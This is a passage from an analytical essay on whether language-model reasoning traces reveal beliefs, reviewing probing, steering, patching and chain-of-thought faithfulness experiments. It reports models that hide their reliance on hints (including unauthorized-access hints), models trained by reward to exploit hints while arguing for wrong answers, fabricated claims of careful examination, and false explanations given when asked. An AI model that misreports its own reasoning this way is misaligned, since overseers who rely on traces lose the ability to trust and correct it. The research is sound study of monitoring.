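where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If a model is equally likely to choose any of four letters, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A prediction that is right 88% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three letters, leaves about 0.72 bits. It therefore carries about 1.28 bits of information about the coming answer, and the activations must carry at least as much, since the probe has no other source.

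However, the same activations also carry information about the correct answer, the wording of the question and much else. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because people use it to find their way around the city and nothing they do with it concerns ink.

What an early pattern in R1 represents depends on what it helps the model do. If it only makes R1 write "B", it is at most about the letter. There would be a much stronger case that it concerns the term "New World Order" if it also helped R1 define the term, reject a false statement about it and answer when the options are in a different order. Success semantics requires this variety of actions, and the early answers involve only the action of writing a letter.

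Yetman argues, against success theorists, that a representation explains robust behaviour, which may be robust failure, so it is a mistake to tie representation to success. A person who always holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. The example is persuasive for paper maps because the people who made the map and the others who read it correctly help settle what it shows. But only the network uses a pattern of activations. If the network's use of a pattern always failed on a proposed interpretation, it would be hard to say why that interpretation was right. Yetman could answer that the pattern might still match the layout of the streets, but a pattern can match many things that the network never uses it for.

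A model may also be unable to put some of its representations into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a set of verbalizable representations, which suggests that a model can report only some of its activations. A probe is not limited to that set, so it could detect information that the model cannot state.

Forced answering gives some indication of what kind of information the probes found. At the start of R1's traces on MMLU, forced answering was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed, so R1 could evidently have given its early answer at once, even though the trace didn't state it. In two of the smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe did not. Those models' activations may have contained an answer that the models couldn't output at that point, or cutting off the reasoning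 suddenly may have disrupted their answers.

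## When text or activations are edited, which changes the answer?

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Suppose a woman has a note in her diary that the pub closes on Mondays, but walks there one Monday without checking it. Anyone who opens the diary can read the note, but it did not guide her walk, so by Whyte's principle it was not her belief.

Editing a model's text or activations can show what guides its answer, but only if the answer changes to match the edit, because random damage to a network also changes many of its answers. Suppose a model has counted four multiples of 25 on its way to the answer 24. If the count guides the answer, changing the count to five should change the answer to 25, which would be correct if there were five multiples. An answer of 7 would show only that the edit had disrupted the model.

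In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited both the text and the activations of one model, GPT-OSS 20B. The text edits had a much larger effect, but the setup of the comparison favoured them.

### Beliefs and values in a grid world

The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, first collecting a key to open the locked door that blocked its way to the goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, wrote a reasoning trace, and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

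Okcu and colleagues first estimated what the model believed and wanted. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes to predict where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They applied one set of probes to the last three tokens of the prompt and another to the last three tokens of the trace. Together, the probes give a probability to each of the grid's 142 possible states. To estimate what the model wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would explain an agent's choices. It gives each state s a value g(s), and the model is more likely to choose an action that leads to a state with a higher value.

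The "belief-action gap" is the expected value that the model loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs:

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the action the agent took, T(s, a) is the state that action leads to from s, and E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities. Okcu and colleagues constructed an example in which moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up, the best choice, has 3.95, a gap of 1.48. An agent that knew exactly where it was could expect 5.34, so knowing the state is worth a further 1.39.

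On average, the gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states they had not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

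This interpretation has two problems. First, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. Because the method assigns high values to the states the model chose to enter, a better fit tends to shrink the gap automatically. Second, the beliefs may not have become less precise. Writing a trace does not change the activations at the end of the prompt, so the more precise information about position probably remained available there. The last tokens of the trace may have encoded something else, such as the next move.

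There is better evidence that the model left information unused. In a related grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the same activations twice, once to predict the model's own moves (45.4% accuracy) and once to predict the best moves (96.0%). In three other cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved. But if it already knew the way was blocked, it did not use that knowledge when it moved.

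### How the model settled on a move

Okcu and colleagues also forced the model to choose a move at many points during 1,276 traces. Its choice changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. In the 753 traces that clearly announced a decision, the forced choice almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. This gap is partly due to a strict definition of an announcement, under which no later sentence could mention a different move. In 63% of all traces, the text had already mentioned some move as a candidate by the time the choice settled.

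For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions about its surroundings: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer to one of these questions switched between right and wrong on only 14 of those occasions. The grid was in view the whole time, and the model mainly had to work out which move would bring it closer to the goal. A belief about that is instrumental in González de Prado Salas's sense, and the six questions don't cover it, so the result doesn't show that beliefs hardly affected the choice.

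### Changing the text

In 396 trials, Okcu and colleagues showed the model the grid from one decision, A, followed by part of the reasoning trace it had written for another decision, B, where it had chosen a different move. The model then had to choose at once. It gave B's move an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, depending on where they had cut the trace, and A's move only 0.129 to 0.165. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

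The effect was strong even when the model was given only the first tenth of B's trace. This is surprising because, over the first tenth of its ordinary traces, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that text guides the choice, but it does not identify which part of the text does, because a transplanted trace includes a description of where the agent is, a plan and often a named move.

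A second experiment added one sentence, a fabricated result of rechecking the grid, which gave the model's second choice as the correct move. The model always switched to that move when the probability of its eventual move had been below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

The model may have copied the move named in the added sentence, which comes just before the model has to name its own. A false statement about the grid would test for a belief more directly. If the trace falsely said there was a wall on the right, an agent trying to keep moving should avoid moving right, but an agent told to bump into a wall should not.

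### Changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last 12 tokens before the model had to answer. They tried steering, which adds a vector to the activations, and patching, which replaces activations with those from another run, called the donor. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended move.

| Edit | Intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
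| Adding a random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few dimensions with the donor's | 0% |
| Replacing everything at the 12 positions, in the best layer | 20.8% |

Steering toward a move was no better than adding noise. Complete replacement changed the move in 25.0% of cases, and changed it to the donor's move in 20.8%. About five in six of the changes were therefore to the donor's move, whereas undirected disruption would produce that move about a third of the time. The sample may have been small, however, since these percentages match 6 and 5 cases out of 24.

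Okcu and colleagues chose this site because a probe could read the model's "decisiveness" there, with a rank correlation of 0.771. But decisiveness is how firmly the model prefers a move, not which move it prefers, so it is less surprising that edits at this site rarely controlled the choice. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no positive control, meaning a steering direction already known to work in this model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the activations don't matter or the method doesn't work. They conclude only that these edits did not reliably control the action.

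### Why the comparison favours text

The two kinds of edit differed greatly in size. The activation edits covered 12 tokens, less than 1% of the median trace's 1,480, and each replacement directly changed activations in only one layer. The rest of the trace and all the activations computed from it stayed in place and still favoured the original move. Replacing the text changed the activations in every layer throughout the transplanted part.

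Every text edit is also an activation edit, and usually a large one. Suppose A's and B's traces have the same length, and someone keeps A's words but replaces all the activations computed from them with those B's words would have produced. The model would then choose exactly as if it had read B's trace, because the network doesn't go back to the earlier words when it computes the next token. For any text edit, some activation edit would have the same effect, so the experiment can't show that text matters more than activations.

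The single inserted sentence is closer in size to the 12-token window, and it changed most choices. But it had the advantage of being in a language the network was trained on. An experimenter can write "left" without knowing how the network represents it, whereas steering requires finding that representation first. The difference between the two results may therefore largely reflect how well researchers understand activations.

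The location of an edit also matters. *SCIT* (2026) studied models that reason by passing vectors from step to step instead of writing words. At the last step, replacing only the current activations transferred the donor's answer weakly, with a score of 0.246, while replacing only the cached activations from earlier positions scored 0.704. Pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe strongly changed the probe's reading but did not produce the intended answer. The grid-world edits likewise left almost all of the cache unchanged.

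Researchers can use rows of dots to change a model's activations while keeping the text constant. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model added numbers while processing a row of dots, and researchers replaced the activations at those dots with activations from a different sum. The answer to the other sum rose by hundreds of places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In a task with two hidden numbers, replacing the activations at only the 12 positions where a probe-like method could read the first number produced 93% of the effect of replacing them all. Most of these edits disrupted the original answer without making the other sum's answer the top choice, but they are still good evidence that the specific content of those activations affects the answer.

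### Steering a model towards an answer

Cox and colleagues, whose probes could often predict a model's answer before it began its trace, also tested whether the same activations influenced that answer. They used five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism. For each set, they averaged the activations just before the trace and computed

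w = average for "yes" answers − average for "no" answers

They then added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model generated. This changed more than half of the answers in many cases. But a model that has stopped making sense will also get about half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so the comparison with random vectors of the same size is more important. Steering along w always changed more answers than steering along random vectors, by the widest margin in the two largest models.

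The steered models often wrote reasoning that supported the new answer. In one question, the golfer Mya finished below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. The steered model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and answered that Ada had come first. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the reasoning was sound but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then answered that this was false.

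The most common traces, though, combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the traces and then rechecked 200 of them. GPT-5-mini had classified 108 of those 200 as having both faults, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailment. More than half of these traces therefore look at least partly like the product of a damaged model.

Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows steering can change the answer without going through the text. That seems right, but the vector was still acting when the model answered, so it may have pushed the model to say "no" then, whatever the model had settled on before the trace. Steering only at the end of the prompt would be a better test of the early belief.

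They also edited the same models' reasoning traces on questions the models had originally answered correctly, either replacing each trace with an ellipsis or making small changes so that it supported the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Questions | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
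| Social behaviour | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronism questions, probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the trace began, and removing the trace did little harm. Yet a misleading trace changed most of the answers. So even when the activations encode an answer early and the model can answer without the trace, text that contradicts that answer can still change it.

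Steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the model used in the grid-world experiments, even on anachronisms, where the probe still worked well. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made this model depend more on the tokens in its reasoning trace. That would fit the grid-world results, but both teams may instead have failed to steer the model because they used the wrong directions.

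Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues had more success with two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They define beliefs as internal representations that guide behaviour, which is close to what Whyte's principle requires. In some prompts, they made a false claim and then asked about it. For example, they wrote that George Auriol worked in London and asked where he worked. The correct answer is Paris, so the two cities compete as answers.

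To find activations that represented either city, the researchers copied activations from the trace into a separate run and had the model describe what they represented. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted the activations as encoding Paris. They then took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them at intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer.

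On the factual questions, the edits succeeded 66.7% to 85.4% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the change. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues counted an edit as a success if it shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction, even if the model's final answer stayed the same. By this standard, an edit with no real effect would succeed about half the time. The results support a causal role for these activations, but they aren't directly comparable to the flips in the grid world. The model also kept writing its trace during the edits, so the effect could have passed through the new text.

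### Which written steps have an effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, forced an answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step is

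½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second test is necessary because traces repeat themselves. Suppose a model has written twice that there are four multiples of 25. Altering the second statement may have no effect while the first is intact, even though the model would use the second if the first were wrong. If the alteration lowers the probability of 24 by 0.1 when the earlier steps are intact and by 0.5 when they are not, the score is the average, 0.3.

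Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Useful and decorative steps were mixed throughout the traces. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

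A step with a low score may still be useful. The test forces an answer immediately after the step, so a step that sets up a later calculation may have no effect yet. This could be one reason later steps tended to score higher. The pruning result is therefore stronger evidence than the scores alone that many steps are dispensable.

In the same paper, Zhao, Sun and colleagues also edited activations without changing the text. They computed the average difference between the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When the model had ignored an altered step, they added this difference to the step's activations to see whether the model would now follow the error. When an altered step had misled the model, they subtracted the difference to see whether the model would recover. The table shows how often the answer changed on competition problems, using the best layer for each method.

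| Model | Follows the error | With a random vector | Recovers from the error | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Nemotron | 35.7% | 4.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The edit could clearly make models use a step they would have ignored. The evidence that it could make them ignore a step is weaker, because random vectors often had the same effect, especially in Nemotron. Adding the difference also roughly tripled the network's attention to the step, meaning the weight given to its tokens in later computation.

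In these cases, the wrong number came from the text, but the activations determined whether it influenced the answer, so crediting either one alone would be misleading. The same sentence can meet Whyte's causal requirement in one run and fail it in another.

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted a flawed step halfway through a model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to decide whether requests for music playlists were acceptable. To track the effect, they found a direction in its activations that separated unsafe requests from safe ones and measured how closely each step of the trace matched it, a method they call Concept Walk.

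In cases labeled easy, the activations soon returned to their earlier course. When asked for a bar-crawl playlist, for example, the model acknowledged the flawed step but quickly corrected itself. In hard cases, such as a request for classic rock, the activations stayed different for many steps and the decision changed.

This contrast partly follows from the method, because Li, Damianou and colleagues defined hard cases as those in which altering the trace changed the outcome. Some of the groups were also small. They edited only the text and measured the activations, so they did not test whether the shift in activations caused the new decision. But their examples show a limitation of the grid-world experiment, in which the model had to choose a move immediately after the inserted sentence. If it had been allowed to keep reasoning, it might have rejected some of the suggestions it followed.

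### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would need edits of similar extent, covering the same tokens and enough layers to remove the old content. It would also need a positive control and the same measure of success for both kinds of edit, because a changed answer, a small shift in probability and a rise in the rankings are very different results.

Researchers would also have to separate words from the activations that normally accompany them. One suitable method, used in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), is to take the activations from one token of a trace and insert them into a run where the model must answer without writing any reasoning. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) leaves the words in place and suppresses their activations in the cache. It targets words that influence what the model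 writes even though the model predicts that removing them would make no difference.

When a model keeps writing after an activation edit, the edit can change the text, and the text can then change the answer. One can separate this route from the rest by running the model three times. Let P₀ be the probability of the target answer with no steering, and P₂ the probability when steering is on and the model writes a new trace under its influence. For the third run, turn the steering off and give the model that new trace to read from the beginning. Call the resulting probability P₁. Then

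P₂ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁)

The first bracket is the part of the effect that the text can produce without steering, and the second is the part that depends on the steered activations themselves. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the text accounts for 0.4 of the total change of 0.7, and the other 0.3 does not go through the text. Running this test on the golfers and limes examples would show how much the invented premises contributed to the wrong answers.

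Finally, both edits should target the same fact, and the experiment should vary the model's task. In the grid world, experimenters could make the model treat the door as open by writing in the trace that it is open or by changing the activations that represent the door. An agent trying to reach the goal should then skip the key and head for the door. An agent whose task is to open the door should stop looking for the key, and an agent asked to describe the room should say that the door is open. An edit that produced all three changes would have altered something that works like a belief about the door, whereas an edit that only made the agent more likely to move right would have altered a movement tendency.

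## What can still be read off an unfaithful trace?

Most people who read a reasoning trace can't edit the model's activations, or insert a false sentence and run the model again. They have to judge what the model believes from the text alone. A trace can fail to report the computation behind an answer in several ways, and some of these limit what a reader can learn more than others. Evidence that traces are often unfaithful therefore doesn't settle how much a reader can learn from one.

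### Four ways to be unfaithful

Suppose a model answers that the product of the numbers from 1 to 100 ends in 24 zeros, and its trace counts the multiples of 5 and of 25. Any of the following could be true:

- The prompt contained a note giving the answer as 24. The note influenced the model, but the trace does not mention it.
- The model had settled on 24 before it wrote anything, and the counts only justify that answer.
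- The model settled on 24 halfway through the trace, then went on weighing 24 against 25 as if it were still undecided.
- The words and numbers do not have their ordinary meaning, like the "24" that stood for fourteen in the shifted list of Catalan numbers.

Only in the case of the omitted note could all the stated beliefs have helped produce the answer as they appear to. The model may have used both the note and the counts. The trace's list of causes is incomplete, but every cause it lists may be real.

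If the model had settled on its answer in advance, the counts did not produce it. The model might still believe them and use them to answer some other question, but getting this one right is no evidence that it does. When a model keeps deliberating after it has settled, as R1 often did on easy factual questions, its later doubts no longer affect anything, though what it wrote before settling may be reliable. If the words lack their ordinary meaning, the reader will attribute the wrong belief to the model even when the answer came entirely from the text.

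### Hints that the model does not mention

Researchers have studied omission the most, because they can create it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the method. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an answer credited to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their traces.

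Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for justification after the fact in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using forced answering after every sentence of a trace. They also cautioned that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether the model writes it before or after reaching its conclusion. Later work has often ignored this caution.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied Turpin's method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option, an answer placed in what looked like the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When an answer relied on a hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For hints like the one about unauthorized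 access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on outcome rewards raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, sees a hint pointing to fish, and argues at length that fish does. The reward depends on whether the hint matches the answer key, so it would be the same whether or not fish causes cancer. If a belief explains the model's success here, it is a belief about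 the hint, and the trace does not state that belief.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests were artificial. The questions were also easy enough that the models did not need to reason in writing. On harder tasks, a model might have to mention what it relies on.

Young repeated the experiment with R1 and 11 other open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. The hints in the 498 questions always pointed to a wrong option. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint's role 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with model size. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the standard for an acknowledgement was looser.

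How often traces are found to acknowledge the hint depends heavily on the standard used. For Young's main results, Claude Sonnet 4 classified each trace by whether it depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
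|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. Nearly all of these traces probably mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. Someone reading the other half would still know that the model had taken in the opinion and could suspect that it mattered, so less is lost than when a trace contains no sign of the hint.

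Young also counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, but an unsure model may sometimes switch just because the prompt's wording changed. In those cases, there was no influence to report in the trace.

### The same question in reverse

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint, since most questions don't contain one. It asks models to compare two things, then repeats the question with the two swapped.

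For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one trace, it explained that the river can't be south of the salt flat because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same reasoning should lead to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

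Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the principle about hemispheres did not guide the model, at least not reliably. As in the pub example, a second action helps identify the belief. A model that believed the river lies north of the salt flat would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Gemini mostly answered no to both, which fits a tendency to answer no to questions of this type.

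Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

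In the river example, accuracy was 99% on the first question and at most 37% on the second. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. A larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly. On some questions, Claude declined to answer for lack of information with the short budget, but made up reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one.

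Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not reflect unfaithfulness at all. The method also detects a bias only when it makes an answer wrong. A model biased towards "no" will be right whenever the correct answer is "no", and its reasoning in those cases may be just as post hoc.

Another explanation is that different wordings lead a model to recall different facts. Models often gave the same film two release dates, depending on the order of the question. If a model recalled a wrong date and then reached its answer by comparing the dates as its trace described, the trace was mistaken but faithful. For the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts. In another 18%, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, as in the river example, so recall cannot explain them. Probes also found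 part of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

The same paper describes a different fault in hard mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but the trace contains no such examination, and in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. The claim of a careful examination is about the model's own reasoning, and the answer would have earned the same mark whether or not that claim was true. Success therefore gives a reader little reason to trust what a model writes about how it is thinking.

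### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint experiments count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network does a huge number of calculations in parallel, so any account of them in a few sentences has to leave things out. On this view, a trace that omits a hint may still be right about everything it includes.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the relevant traces failed to mention the hint. They also checked these traces in other ways, one of which was to train the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and see whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the traces that this method could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten, whichever hint they used. The figures for Gemma 3 4B were consistently lower.

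Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 traces per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k such traces would mention the hint. This measure, faithful@k, is Pass@K applied to mentioning the hint instead of answering correctly. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata or marked the suggested option with black squares, the score hardly rose as k increased.

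Zaman and Srivastava take a score that rises with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness and a flat score as a sign of real unfaithfulness. But the score rises whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, faithful@16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, although 87% of traces would still omit it. Sixteen separate attempts are not equivalent to one longer explanation, and a user normally reads only one attempt. Claude's and R1's unfaithful traces were also longer than their faithful ones, which counts against a simple lack of space as the reason for the omissions.

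A different experiment supports their argument better. They took traces that did not mention the hint and combined them with questions that did or did not contain it. Let x be the original question and c the trace the model wrote for it, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint and the trace that followed. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

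indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose p(x, c) is 0.1. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 0.3. Keeping the old question but using the new trace raises it to 0.5, so the new trace adds 0.4 by itself, although it never mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the metadata, which gives the answer away, and smaller for the black squares.

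These traces helped produce the answers, so they were more than justifications, but the statements in them may or may not have been beliefs. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for a pub and then says she is going there because it sells cider. She can be right about the cider even though she leaves out the advertisement, and if she would stay home when the cider ran out, that belief is guiding her. But if she would have found some reason to visit whichever pub had advertised, the cider is an excuse. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases in a model by moving the hint to another option and checking whether the stated facts change to support that option.

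The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, defends reading traces on more general grounds. The trace and the answer may both come from earlier reasoning inside the network, in which case the trace could accurately record that reasoning without affecting the answer. Many tests of faithfulness rule this out by assuming that the question leads to the trace and that only the trace leads to the answer. Traces leave out some influences on the answer, but so do people when they explain a decision, partly because they don't know them all.

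The essay illustrates the problem by describing a psychology experiment in which a machine takes over the subject's voice, says that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then returns control for the subject to name the language of Paris. A subject who says "French" is telling the truth, but a test that corrupts traces would count the answer as unfaithful. This is a good objection to any test that inserts text into a model's trace and requires the model to follow it. It does not apply to the hint experiments, where the models wrote the whole trace themselves. The author has since withdrawn the essay's account of Turpin's experiments, but not its conclusions.

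Models sometimes write accurate traces that have little effect on their answers. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a hint and measured how probable the final answer was after each step of the trace. In two small models trained to imitate R1, traces that never credited the hint often moved the model towards the hinted answer. In QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the hinted answer was probable before the trace began and stayed so throughout. Even when QwQ's trace openly credited the hint, probably accurately, the answer did not depend on that admission.

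Omission and justification after the fact may be most common on different questions. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), unfaithful traces were more likely where a model's beliefs were weak, while answers that were the same with and without a trace occurred mostly where its beliefs were strong. Readers therefore can't conclude that a trace is false just because the model did not need it, or infer from an omission that the rest of the trace had no effect on the answer.

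### Judging which steps mattered

An incomplete trace might still show which steps led to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can identify those steps from the text. They define a step's importance as its advantage, which is the chance of reaching the final answer just after the model writes the step minus the chance just before. They estimated this by restarting the model 50 times from each point in the trace.

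In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first remark, about the set-up of the problem, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led it to find a sign error and raised the chance of its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not tell from the wording which remark mattered.

Steps that clearly changed the chance of success were rare, at about 2% of the total for the main model, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode. Judges that only read the text were poor at finding them. Du and colleagues then trained other models to find these steps and examined the 0.5% that those models ranked as most important. In responses with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the selected steps really were important, close to the best result the noisy estimates allowed. In responses with a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were, out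 of a possible 72%. This is probably because an obvious blunder is easier to recognize than the step that makes a solution work.

This is less damaging than it sounds for someone interested in beliefs. If a model always eventually counts the multiples of 25, its chance of answering 24 is equally high before and after it writes the count. The count then has no advantage, even if the model would answer 20 without it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero. A reader could therefore be right that the count is a belief behind the answer, even though the count fails their test.

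The same measure can help identify answers that a model settled on in advance. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time in its thinking mode, 100 stories whose narrators most people had judged to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the chances. With a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The hint seems to have decided most of the answers at the outset, leaving the reasoning with little effect on them whether or not it mentioned the hint. On mathematical problems without hints, by contrast, models were set on a wrong answer from the first step in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses without the thinking mode, and in about 12% with it.

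### Asking the model why

When a trace leaves the reason for an answer unclear, asking the model is an unreliable way to learn it, as Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave out an obvious choice, in this case Einstein. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him. The table gives averages over 50 lists.

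| Model | Still listed, extreme reason | Reason disclosed | Still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the models listed the obvious choice more than 99% of the time, so the sentence clearly affected them. But when asked, they usually gave another reason, such as covering more fields of science. The true rates of disclosure may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every run with an inserted sentence, including those in which the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain.

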